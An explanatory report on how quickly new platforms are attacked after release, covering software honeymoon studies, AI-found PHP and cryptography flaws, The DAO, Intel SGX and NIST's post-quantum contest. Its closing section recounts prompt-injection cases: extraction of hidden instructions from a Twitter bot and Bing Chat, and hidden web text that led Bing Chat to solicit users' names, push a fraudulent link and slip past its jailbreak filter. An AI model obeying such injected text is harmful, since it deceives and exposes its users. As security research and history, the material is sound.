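Some releases get no honeymoon because they ship with a vulnerability that is already public. On the day Microsoft released Windows 7, testers found that it was vulnerable to several viruses written for Windows XP. Clark and colleagues put the share of such cases at 21%, but they describe it in their text as a share of all flaws inherited from earlier versions and in their table as a share of first vulnerabilities. The table's description makes more sense, since the same table gives the effect on the honeymoon. When they took these already known exploits into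 account, the median honeymoon fell from 110 days to 83 and the median ratio fell from 1.54 to 1.0, which means the typical release no longer did better than chance. Closed-source products did worst, as 34% of them had the problem and their median honeymoon fell to 60 days.

Shipping a publicly known flaw is a clear example of security debt, and developers do it partly out of habit. Clark and colleagues cite engineers from Coverity, a company whose tools search code for bugs. When the tools found a thousand or more bugs in a customer's program, customers most often recorded the existing bugs, left them alone and fixed only new ones, because changing old code might break something that worked. This is sensible for ordinary bugs, but it leaves in place code that attackers have had years to study.

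The same reasoning complicates one of the best-known claims for Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, the process that grew out of Bill Gates's 2002 memo. Clark and colleagues point out that Windows Vista had 66 vulnerabilities in its first year, more than twice the 28 that Windows XP, developed without the process, had in its own first year. Vista's apparent 45% improvement comes from comparing its 66 with 119 in XP, which had been out for six years by then. They take this as support for their view that familiarity drives discovery, and note that 61% of Vista's vulnerabilities came from earlier versions of Windows.

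This comparison does not show that Microsoft's process failed, because the number of reports depends on how hard people look for flaws as well as on the quality of the code. Many more people were looking for flaws in Windows in 2007 than in 2001, so a better-built product could still attract more reports.

### OpenBSD over seven and a half years

The honeymoon study covers the first few flaws in a release. Researchers already disagreed about whether software gets safer over a longer period. Rescorla had argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery over many years. If the supply of flaws never runs down, finding and patching them takes a lot of work and achieves little.

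Ozment and Schechter's 2006 paper, "Milk or Wine: Does Software Security Improve with Age?", studied OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long given priority to security. They chose it partly because if its security did not improve with age, software from less careful developers presumably would not improve either. They traced 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 back through the code to find out when each had entered it. Of these, 87 (62%) were already in the first version studied.

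Old code produced most of the flaws because it made up most of the system. After seven and a half years and 14 further versions, at least 61% of the lines of code had not changed since that first version. There was no sign that old code was worse than newer code. Some of the highest rates of flaws per line came in version 2.4, which added new security functions, including software for encrypting connections. Ozment and Schechter suspect that more people search such code for flaws, so a high count may reflect the amount of searching as much as the quality of the code.

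Reports of the old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. A statistical model put the expected rate at about one every 20 days at the start and one every 42 days at the end. The improvement was slow, however. Half of the old flaws that were found took at least 2.6 years to find, and the model estimated that about a third of the original flaws were still undiscovered when the study ended. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both products became more secure, although today's developers did not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors.

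The two main studies are compatible, because discovery can speed up over the first months, as attackers learn a new release, and slow down over the following years, as the flaws in unchanged code run out. This is roughly the S-shaped curve, although Clark and colleagues found that its three phases did not match their data in detail. The early period matters more to a company deciding how long to watch a product after release, because reports that arrive at a slow, steady rate in the first quarter may come faster afterward.

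### What the 110 days cannot tell the maker of a new platform

All these figures count public reports, not attacks. Ozment and Schechter point out that vulnerability reports do not record how many people were searching, for how long, or how skilled they were. A long honeymoon may therefore mean only that few people were looking, as with WEP.

Most of the releases in the honeymoon study were also new versions of established products. A new edition of Firefox has millions of users, a decade of published research on browsers and many people who know its code. The first chatbot or the first wireless standard has none of these. It would be a mistake to treat 110 days as a forecast for such a product, and the findings on reuse suggest that the actual time could be longer or shorter. Attackers might take much longer to break unfamiliar code. But few new platforms are made entirely of new code, and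 attackers can use what they already know about the borrowed parts. For example, an old virtualisation flaw led to repairs to Muse, Meta's personal agent, before its launch in 2026.

Clark and colleagues suggest that a stable new release can have a substantial honeymoon whatever its makers' security practices. We should therefore expect a quiet first three months from a new product of any kind, whether or not it is secure. A company that widens access because nothing has gone wrong in that time has learned very little about the product's security.

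### How fast attackers use a known flaw

More recent figures mostly measure the time to exploit instead, which runs from the release of a fix for a flaw to the first known use of that flaw by attackers. It is negative when the attack comes first. The longest series comes from Google, whose subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins for clients. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) reported an average of 63 days in 2018, minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025.

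In 2018, a company that installed every fix within a month would have been ahead of the average attack, but by 2025 even installing fixes on the day of release would have been too late. *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual report (Kutscher, 2026), describes attackers as routinely exploiting flaws before a patch exists.

However, a few long-running secret attacks can make the average misleading by lowering it a lot. Suppose attackers start using three flaws five days after the fix and a fourth flaw 43 days before it. The mean is minus 7 days, even though prompt patching would have stopped three of the four attacks. The average also excludes flaws that attackers never use, so it doesn't measure how likely a given flaw is to be attacked.

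Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted severe vulnerabilities with confirmed attacks soon after publication, and found that they rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. The median time from publication to an entry in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities fell from 8.5 days to 5.0. That interval includes the time officials took to confirm the attack and add the entry, so the attacks began earlier. Faster processing by officials could account for some of the drop. Both companies sell protection against these attacks and have a reason to stress the danger, but their separate counts, made in different ways, show the same trend.

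The three measures have different starting points:

| Measure | Starts with | Ends with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeymoon period (Clark and colleagues) | Release of a product version | First public exploitable vulnerability | Median of 110 days, using reports from 1999 to 2008 |
| Time to exploit (Kutscher) | Release of a fix | First known attack | Mean of −7 days in 2025 |
| Time to official listing (Rapid7) | Publication of a severe vulnerability | Entry in the US catalogue | Median of 5.0 days in 2025 |

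The invented email assistant shows how much the first two measures can differ. It came out on 1 March and a researcher published the first attack on 9 April, so the honeymoon was 39 days. A criminal used the weakness on 30 June and the company fixed it on 14 July, so the time to exploit was minus 14 days. If the company counted its April filter as the fix, the time to exploit would be plus 76 days, but the honeymoon would still be 39 days.

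A fall in the time to exploit therefore doesn't mean that honeymoons have become shorter. The 2025 figures come mostly from older products. According to Help Net Security, the three vulnerabilities Mandiant saw most often that year were in SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint, all well-established business software. Attackers exploited all three before a fix existed. After the SharePoint fix came out, at least three more groups began exploiting the same flaw against customers who had not installed the fix.

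During the honeymoon, before anyone finds the first flaw in a new platform, its maker may feel no urgency about building a system for sending out fixes quickly. Once someone finds that flaw, the time to exploit starts to matter, and the maker may have less than a week to send out a fix.

### Whether AI now supplies the familiarity

If honeymoons exist because attackers need months to learn a new system, a tool that could understand the system in an afternoon should end them. AI models can now read very large programs and retain what they learned from the last one.

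The time-to-exploit series is weak evidence that AI is causing software to be exploited sooner. Most of the fall, from 63 days to minus 1, had happened by 2024, before AI agents were much use for finding flaws. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. Kutscher connects the recent figures with growing use of zero-days and attacks on network equipment that ordinary security tools cannot monitor. Rapid7 found that attackers were using AI to do familiar things faster, such as writing convincing phishing messages and correcting malicious code.

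The evidence from late 2026 is stronger. In 2025, Tech Monitor reported the NCSC's forecast that AI would shorten the already brief gap between the disclosure of a flaw and its use. In November 2026, the agency published its annual review and *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), an assessment of threats up to 2028. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that, in the review, the agency blamed "years of technical debt" for weaknesses that AI was now exposing. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said that large companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and that Linux kernel developers had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

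Three weeks later the NCSC did report a rise in attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that criminals had been using AI agents built for authorised security testing since September, often with cheap open models. These agents worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly and learned immediately from failed attempts, but they were easy to detect, at least for now. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. An exposed password or key might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an agent could find it in minutes.

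We learn more from these attacks about neglected systems than about new ones, because an agent that tries many systems for an easy way in has not learned how to break unfamiliar ones. A test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, is more relevant. On 1 December, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two AI models had solved the institute's hardest hacking range, a practice network for attackers, in which nobody had planted a flaw. The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours. The test result shows that models can break in without a planted flaw, but not how often such attacks would work against defended companies.

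### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP offers the clearest public example of AI finding and exploiting flaws in software that people had studied for decades. About 70% of websites depend on it, and it was one of the 38 products in the honeymoon study. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical vulnerabilities, together called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in.

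OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits the security firm Calif with using GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, independently discovered that flaw and a second one. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* described a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers. Researchers working with AI turned it into working exploits in two weeks. Reports differ on how long the flaws had existed; Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, wrote only that they had survived for years. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, called the finding one of AI's most consequential security discoveries so far.

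The PHP flaws took longer to repair than to exploit. OpenAI spent about two months coordinating the work with PHP's maintainers, researchers and companies that protect websites. Details then leaked before the planned announcement (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*). The first exploitation attempt Amazon recorded came four days before the patches, a time to exploit of minus 4 days (InfoQ, 2026, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*). *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reported that several other security companies had also seen attempts before the release.

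On the day of the release, nobody had established how many organisations, if any, attackers had broken into. Many website owners took their sites offline that day, but Popular AI pointed out that they did so as a precaution, so the shutdowns do not show that anyone had hacked the sites.

*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that AI found the flaws before attackers did. The dates fit this claim, since the first recorded attempts to exploit them came near the end of the two months of repair work. But a careful attacker might have left no trace, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model helps defenders. The early attempts also don't prove that attackers had their own AI that could find such flaws, since they may have learned of them from the leak.

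The PHP case suggests that AI removes much of the work of becoming familiar with old code. People had had years to find these flaws, and once researchers used AI on one of them, a usable attack took two weeks. By 26 October, another serious bug related to the first two had been reported (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*). The honeymoon study would predict this gap of days between flaws once people know where to look, and AI makes it easy for many of them to look at once.

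It is less clear that AI would do the same for a new platform. PHP's code is public, and a model trained on the internet has probably seen a lot of PHP and many discussions of its past flaws. A model would have much less to work from with a new product whose code is secret. In Clark and colleagues' data, which end in January 2008, access to the code did not shorten the honeymoon, perhaps because people took so long to read it. If AI can now read code quickly, that result may no longer hold, and makers of open products would lose the most time. Testing this would require a new study of honeymoons, because an average time to exploit is not a substitute.

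### Using the same tools before release

The skills that help an attacker learn a product also help its maker. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* notes that the ability to discover vulnerabilities efficiently is useful to developers but also lets malicious people attack at greater speed and scale. Before release, the maker has an advantage it will never have again, because it has the code and design documents, can change anything it likes, and has no customers yet for outsiders to attack.

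The British government has tried this kind of search on systems already in use. Project DROMOS began as a four-week trial of advanced AI models on government networks. Martin reported that it then expanded and found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical. The NCSC expects defenders to keep a structural advantage because they own the systems, can monitor them and can decide what counts as normal behaviour, but only if they invest in using that advantage. According to Martin, David Chismon, one of the agency's chief technology officers, has said that AI will probably help attackers more in the short term because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

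Chismon's worry applies mainly to defending running systems, where a program that reacts wrongly can cut off real users. A search before release carries less risk, because a false alarm takes up only the time needed to check it. The maker still has to fix the flaws the search finds, and the PHP maintainers needed two months and a great deal of outside help to deal with two. A company that receives a list of several hundred flaws one week before launch will be tempted to ship anyway, for the reasons Ross Anderson gave in 2001. In November 2026 the British government was planning to consult on whether to make technology companies liable for breaches that their insecure products cause. Liability would give companies a stronger reason to delay a launch.

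Searching the code also finds only certain kinds of flaw. A tool can detect a missing check in PHP because programmers have made the same mistake thousands of times. When an AI assistant follows an instruction hidden in an email, there may be no faulty line of code for the tool to find.

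## 2015 to 2025: smart contracts, secure processors and encryption attacked before adoption

Finding a flaw early helps only if the maker can still change the product. In the decade from 2015, two new platforms went into use while researchers were already publishing attacks on them. One was The DAO, an investment fund run by code, and the other was Intel SGX, a processor feature meant to hide data from a computer's owner. For much of that decade, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, invited anyone to try to break new encryption schemes before people had to depend on them.

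### The DAO

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that thousands of computers maintain jointly. Ethereum, launched in July 2015, let anyone publish such a program and send it ether, the network's currency. An author could not normally edit a contract once it was running. Investors liked this because no manager could change the terms or steal the money, but it also made mistakes hard to fix.

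The German company Slock.it wrote the contract for The DAO. Investors would vote on which projects to fund, and those who disagreed could split off and take their share. The sale opened on 30 April 2016 and raised about 12 million ether, worth some $150 million, in four weeks. According to a 2017 report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Slock.it had assured the public that a security company had spent five days on the code and left no stone unturned.

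On 27 May, the day before the sale closed, the researchers Dino Mark, Vlad Zamfir and Emin Gün Sirer called for a moratorium on the fund's activity. Their paper described ways to manipulate the voting, but not the flaw the thief later used. Peter Vessenes, a blockchain developer, described that flaw on 9 June as a common fault in Ethereum contracts. Slock.it replied on 12 June that no DAO money was at risk, but the theft began on 17 June.

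The contract paid a departing investor before reducing the investor's recorded balance. Its developers had assumed that a payment would finish before anything else could happen. On Ethereum, however, a payment could start a program belonging to the recipient, and that program could request another withdrawal before the balance was reduced. Every computer on the network ran the contract correctly. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, wrote two days later that thefts of this kind came from a difference between what the code did and what its developers had intended.

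The thief took about 3.6 million ether, close to a third of the fund. Slock.it had already proposed security changes, but the fund could adopt new code only through a vote of its investors, which took at least two weeks. A delay in The DAO's own rules saved the money by stopping the thief from spending it for several weeks. Meanwhile, volunteers used the same flaw to move the rest of the fund out of reach. Ethereum's developers proposed an update to freeze the stolen ether, then dropped it on 28 June when researchers showed that attackers could use it to clog the network. On 20 July most of the network adopted a "hard fork", a change to the shared ledger that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could get it back.

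The reversal was controversial. Under The DAO's published terms, the code took priority over any English description of it, so on one reading the thief had only used the contract as written. Opponents of the fork also feared that a majority able to cancel one transaction would cancel others. Supporters replied that no investor had meant to agree to the theft, and that one thief would otherwise own more than 4% of all ether. An informal poll weighted by holdings showed a large majority in favour, but the participants held only about 5% of all ether. A minority kept running the old ledger, where the theft was never reversed, under the name Ethereum Classic.

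Few later victims could expect a similar rescue. In November 2017, a fault in a widely used wallet contract locked up more than 500,000 ether, and the network did not fork to release it.

### Intel SGX

Whoever runs a computer can normally read everything in its memory, so a hospital that processes patient records on rented machines risks exposing them to the machines' owner. In 2015 Intel began selling processors with Software Guard Extensions (SGX). A program could put its secrets in an enclave, a region of memory that the processor encrypted and that even the operating system could not read. Each processor also held a secret key, which it used to sign an attestation, a statement of which program was running in the enclave. The hospital could check the attestation before sending any records.

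In May 2015, before the processors went on sale, Yuanzhong Xu, Weidong Cui and Marcus Peinado published an attack on an early system designed for SGX. They showed that a hostile operating system could recover text and the outlines of images by watching which pages of memory a protected program used. Intel left this problem to programmers, who would have to write code whose memory use revealed nothing. Such code is hard to write, and having to write it takes away much of the appeal of a ready-made protection.

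Foreshadow, which two research teams discovered independently and reported to Intel in January 2018, was worse because careful programming did not prevent it. To save time, a modern processor starts on instructions before checking whether they are allowed, and discards the results if they are not. The discarded work left traces in the cache, a small store of recently used data, although SGX's designers had assumed it left none. An attacker could work out the enclave's secrets by timing later operations.

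The teams used Foreshadow to extract a processor's attestation key. Anyone with that key could sign a false statement and persuade the hospital that an ordinary program was a sealed enclave. To protect users' privacy, Intel had designed the signatures not to identify individual processors, so one stolen key cast doubt on attestations from machines that had not been attacked.

Intel released its fixes alongside the researchers' findings on 14 August 2018, about seven months after the first report. It changed the processors' internal software to clear the cache and issued new attestation keys. Some customers also had to switch off a feature that lets two programs share a processor core, which slowed their machines. Intel removed the flaw from the hardware only in later generations of chips. It could not rewire processors it had already sold, so a workaround could slow those machines for as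 long as they were in use.

In 2019 researchers caused errors in an enclave's calculations by lowering the processor's voltage. In 2022 a flaw called ÆPIC Leak exposed leftover enclave data without relying on work the processor had discarded. Researchers used it to obtain the master key of Secret Network, a blockchain that relied on SGX to keep transactions private. The key could decrypt every private transaction since the network's launch. Ethereum could use a fork to return investors' ether, but a fork cannot undo the exposure of private data.

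By then Intel had dropped SGX from its newer desktop and laptop processors, while keeping it in servers. In autumn 2025 three research groups attacked the servers by placing a small device between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM's device cost about $50. WireTap's cost under $1,000 and recovered an attestation key from an up-to-date machine. TEE.fail extended the approach to newer memory and to rival products. To protect much more memory, Intel had adopted a simpler encryption that always produced the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address, and the attackers exploited this repetition.

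Intel responded that SGX is not designed to withstand people with physical access to the memory. This limit is reasonable for a locked data centre, but it means SGX does not protect against the machine's owner, whom many customers had bought it to guard against. No theft from ordinary users through these flaws is publicly known, and an enclave still makes spying harder. But customers who took the original promise literally did not have the protection they were relying on.

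### A contest to break encryption before anyone used it

Public-key cryptography lets two strangers set up a secret key over a public line, and lets a phone check that an update comes from its maker. Most of these methods depend on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Nobody has built such a machine, but replacing encryption takes many years, and a spy can record messages now and read them later. NIST therefore asked for post-quantum schemes, which run on ordinary computers and should resist attackers with either ordinary or quantum computers.

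NIST issued the call in December 2016. According to *Status Report on the Third Round* (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022), researchers submitted 82 schemes, and NIST accepted 69, posted them online and asked the public to attack them. It kept 26 for a second round in January 2019 and 15 for a third in July 2020. Teams could make small corrections between rounds but no major redesigns, so attackers did not have to start again each time. NIST's *Workshops and Timeline* (2017) lists six public conferences on the schemes between 2018 and 2025.

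NIST also stated in advance what would count as a break. For general-purpose encryption, the definition amounts to a game. The attacker chooses two messages and receives the encryption of one of them, picked at random. The attacker may ask for the decryption of anything except that ciphertext, and then has to say which message it contains. A blind guess is right half the time, so the measure of success is

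advantage = |P(correct guess) − ½|.

A scheme fails if an attacker can gain a meaningful advantage with less than a stated amount of computing resources. In the lowest of NIST's five strength categories, an attack must require more resources than trying every key of AES-128, a standard cipher with 2¹²⁸ possible keys. Alagic and colleagues describe disagreements over how to weigh memory use against computing time in this comparison, and over how much work some attacks need.

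Rainbow, a digital signature scheme, was one of seven finalists in the third round. It improved on an older design, Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar (UOV), by arranging its equations in layers, which made signatures smaller and faster to check. A series of papers showed that attackers could exploit the layers, which Rainbow's designers had assumed was impossible. On 24 February 2022 Ward Beullens published an attack that took a weekend on a laptop against the smallest version, as *Explaining the Rainbow Attack* (2022) reported the next day. NIST dropped Rainbow because a version large enough to be safe might have no advantage over UOV. It also dropped GeMSS, a related signature scheme, after a separate attack recovered its secret keys.

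SIKE lasted a little longer. It built on a method from 2011 in which each side hides a secret route between two mathematical curves. The method also required each side to publish some extra points on the curves, which the designers assumed would not help an attacker. *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023) lists earlier work that used such points against unusual versions of the method. NIST advanced SIKE to its fourth round on 5 July 2022. On 30 July, *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (Doge Protocol, 2022), a post on NIST's public forum, linked to a new paper in which Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru recovered the secret using these points and a theorem from the 1990s.

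Their program broke the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on one processor core. Two days later, *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) gave running times of about 2, 8 and 20 hours for the larger versions. Their program also solved a $50,000 Microsoft challenge within minutes, according to Computing's *Post-quantum cryptography candidate cracked in hours using simple CPU*. NIST's page for SIKE now carries a notice from the SIKE team that the scheme is insecure and should not be used.

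Hardly anyone had to do anything in response. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on some web traffic in 2019, but always together with a conventional scheme, so an attacker would have had to break both. NIST had other candidates, and in August 2024 it published its first three finished standards: ML-KEM for setting up secret keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. In March 2025 it chose HQC as a backup for ML-KEM because HQC uses different mathematics, so an attack that broke ML-KEM would be unlikely to break it too (Red Hot Cyber quotes NIST's Dustin Moody on the reasoning). SecurityWeek's *NIST Announces HQC as Fifth Standardized Post Quantum Algorithm* gave 2027 as the expected date for the final HQC standard.

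SIKE had survived more than four years of public review, and its underlying method 11 years, before a single paper broke it late in the contest. A later discovery could also break a scheme that NIST has already approved. The contest dealt mostly with mathematics, whereas SGX failed partly because its hardware leaked information while running. NIST tried to reduce this gap by asking researchers to study such leaks before standardisation. Alagic and colleagues note that with earlier standards, most of that work had come in the decades afterwards. Even so, in late 2023 researchers found that several programs for Kyber, the scheme behind ML-KEM, leaked information about secret keys through the time that one calculation took. Developers could correct the programs without changing the scheme.

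### AI-found weaknesses and the standards in December 2026

AI models are now finding attacks too. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, one of nine signature schemes that NIST had advanced in a later contest after 18 months of review. Claude needed about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. No product in use depended on HAWK, and HSToday's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Cryptography Algorithms for Third Review* estimated that the next phase of evaluation would take about two years. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that this is about the best time for AI to have become good at codebreaking, because the world is still choosing its new schemes.

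On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two schemes already in use. One paper contains a new attack for quantum computers that an internal version of the company's Claude model found. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that ML-KEM protected about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare's network, usually paired with an older scheme.

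The attack does not break either standard. It concerns how the attacker's work grows as the lattices get larger. If n measures the size of one building block of the lattice, experts had expected the work to grow roughly like 2 raised to a multiple of n. In the new attack, with the number of blocks fixed, it grows like

n^(O(log n)),

which is far slower once n is large. The simplest formula of this kind, n^(log₂ n), gives 2⁶⁴ for n = 256 and only 2⁴⁰⁰ for n of about a million. But the real attack has enormous additional costs that such a formula leaves out. Both standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding blocks. At their smallest settings the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the statement of a panel of outside cryptographers. This is vastly more than the older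 attacks need, and those are already out of reach.

CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, though it is unclear whether the improvements will threaten the standards. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum schemes, choosing the strongest settings a system can support and standardising more schemes based on different mathematics. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advised organisations that already use the standards to change nothing for now, because hurried changes carry a greater risk of mistakes. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster.

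Part of that urgency came from separate findings. On 2 December, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in current use but posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said these weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, according to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026). The companies did not name the affected algorithms or describe their methods. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that they had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. No practical break of any encryption in use is on the public record.

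Replacing the cryptography already in use will be a large job. BagheeraAltered (2026) notes in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* that Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum schemes in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. From 15 March, Chrome will stop trusting a common type of key that certificate authorities use to vouch for websites. HAWK was not yet in use, so the attack on it did not require a replacement effort, and its discoverers could publish the details at once. The companies holding the December findings have to weigh every detail against the harm it could do.

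### What AI developers could copy from the contest

Open publication would be the easiest part of NIST's process for AI developers to copy, at least partially. Unlike the committee behind WEP, NIST gave every attacker the full design for free. An AI developer could publish how a new model family generates text, what its filters check and which actions its tools allow. Publishing the model itself is a harder decision, because anyone could then copy the product or remove its safety training. A company can instead give selected outsiders full access under contract, but far fewer people would then be looking for flaws.

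Giving testers public credit is also inexpensive. Castryck, Decru and Beullens published under their own names and became well known in their field for breaking other people's cryptographic schemes. SIKE's designers openly accepted that it had been broken. A tester who has to sign a secrecy agreement gets paid but may never get that recognition, and other researchers cannot build on the result.

Allowing enough time is more difficult. More than seven and a half years passed between NIST's call and its first standards, and few AI companies would hold back a product for even one year. But a model family usually exists as a research idea before anyone sells it, so outsiders could start studying small experimental models well before the first commercial release. Some of what they learned might not apply to larger models, and the company would still have to test the finished system.

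The freedom to reject a candidate may matter most. NIST lost little by dropping Rainbow because it sells none of the schemes and began with 69 of them. A company usually has less freedom, with one new model, a launch date and investors who have funded the launch. It can gain some of that freedom by keeping an older model in service and deciding before testing which results would stop the launch. An outside body could also decide whether to launch, but it would need some power to enforce its decision.

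The contest's precise definition of a break has no general equivalent for AI models. People disagree about whether an answer about poisons is dangerous or educational, and an answer that is harmless to give one reader may help another poison someone. Narrower rules can be exact. A test can check the rule "The assistant must never send a customer's mail to a new address without the customer's approval", but that rule covers only one kind of harm. Complete breaks are the easiest to verify. Green's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that anyone can run the code for an attack like the one on HAWK and see whether it recovers the key. Experts still have to judge whether claims of subtler improvements mean what they appear to mean.

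A developer may retrain an AI model, rewrite its instructions, adjust its filters and connect new tools within a month, and any of these changes can reopen an old weakness or create a new one. A failed attack on an AI service is therefore weaker evidence of security once the service has changed, whereas researchers can still learn from an attack that failed last year against ML-KEM, which is the same scheme in every browser that uses it. Developers could freeze a version for testing, as NIST froze its candidates, but the result would apply only to that version and the tools connected to it.

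### The cases before AI, and the ones nobody recorded

| Case | Release to first public demonstration | Release to first known malicious use | Discovery to effective fix | At stake | Ease of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java in Navigator 2.0 | Under 15 weeks | None in the main published list | 26 days to a patch; longer for the deeper flaw | Files and company networks | Easy for single flaws, hard for the design |
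| WEP | About three years | Not known | Several years | Everything sent over the wireless network | Hard: new standard and often new equipment |
| Office macros on Windows | No clear date | 1995 at the latest | More than six years before the main effort began | Documents and working time | Moderate, but old habits and old files remained |
| The DAO | 27 days to published warnings; 40 to a description of the flaw | 48 days | 41 days, by changing the ledger | 3.6 million ether taken from a $150 million fund | Very hard; needed most of the network to agree |
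| Intel SGX | Before release, on an early system; about three years to Foreshadow | None publicly known | About seven months for Foreshadow; none for the 2025 attacks | Enclave secrets and attestation keys | Partial for chips already sold |
| SIKE | More than four and a half years after submission | None known | No fix; its team withdrew support | A $50,000 prize and the designers' hopes | Unnecessary: other schemes were available |

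The intervals in the last row start from SIKE's submission to NIST because the scheme never had a general release. For The DAO, the date of Vessenes's post is used as the discovery date, although the thief may have known of the flaw earlier.

These six cases cannot show how often new platforms fail, since most were included because they failed. Suppose that companies release 100 platforms and 10 suffer a serious security failure. If historians write about eight of the failures and only two of the 90 successes, a reader who counts the published cases will conclude that 80% of platforms fail, when the true figure is 10%. There is little to write about when a company finds a fault in testing, delays its launch by a month and never has an incident. ML-KEM's survival so far is as much a part of the record as SIKE's collapse, though it is less interesting to write about.

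Failures can also go unrecorded. Someone who stole secrets from an SGX enclave, for example, might have left no trace. The table therefore omits some harms as well as some successes, and nobody knows which omission is larger.

Averaging the known intervals between release and first attack also makes attacks look faster than they are, because it leaves out platforms that nobody has broken yet. If a platform is still unbroken after five years, we know only that its interval is longer than five years. Medical researchers handle the same problem by counting patients who are still alive at the end of a study as having survived at least that long. To do this for computing platforms, someone would have to list them on the day of release, before anyone knew which ones would fail.

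## 2022 to 2025: chatbots gained web access, images, tools and browsers

Prompt injection was already a named problem with no known fix before most of the products it affects existed. From 2023, developers connected language models to web pages, images, computer desktops, company email and finally browsers logged in to their users' accounts. Each connection let more strangers put text into a model's input, and researchers often had a working attack within days.

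### Prompt injection gets its name

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, following instructions in text it had been told to translate instead of translating it. The next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the programmer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection" (Willison, 2022). He compared it to SQL injection because developers were building products by pasting customers' text after their own instructions. He hoped for an equivalent of the parameterised query, with separate inputs for the instructions and the text. OpenAI already offered a model with two such inputs, but it still followed instructions inserted in the text.

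On 15 September 2022 a recruitment company released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Twitter users got it to reveal its instructions and to post a mock threat against the American president. The only known harm was embarrassment. A day later, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to prevent SQL injection but had no reliable way to prevent prompt injection, and that he wanted one before he released anything built on such models. Companies that released products anyway knowingly took on security debt, because they could see what protection they would need but nobody could yet build it.

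### Web pages and images

Microsoft (2023) launched Bing Chat as a limited preview on 7 February and planned to admit millions of people within weeks. Bing Chat searched the web and summarised what it found, and a sidebar in the Edge browser could answer questions about the page the user had open. The next day Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, used prompt injection to extract the chatbot's hidden instructions, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Microsoft confirmed on 14 February that the instructions were genuine. The attack harmed no users because Liu had carried it out in his own conversation.

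Web access also let people attack someone else's conversation, which Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) called indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They built mock assistants to study such attacks before Bing Chat came out. They then tested Bing Chat itself through the Edge sidebar, using pages stored on their own computers so that the public could not come across them.

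Text hidden from human readers on a web page took control of Microsoft's chatbot. The chatbot coaxed a test user into giving a name, promoted a fraudulent link and denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. Microsoft's filter ended a conversation if the user typed a known jailbreak (wording that gets a model to ignore its safety training), but missed such wording when it came from a web page.

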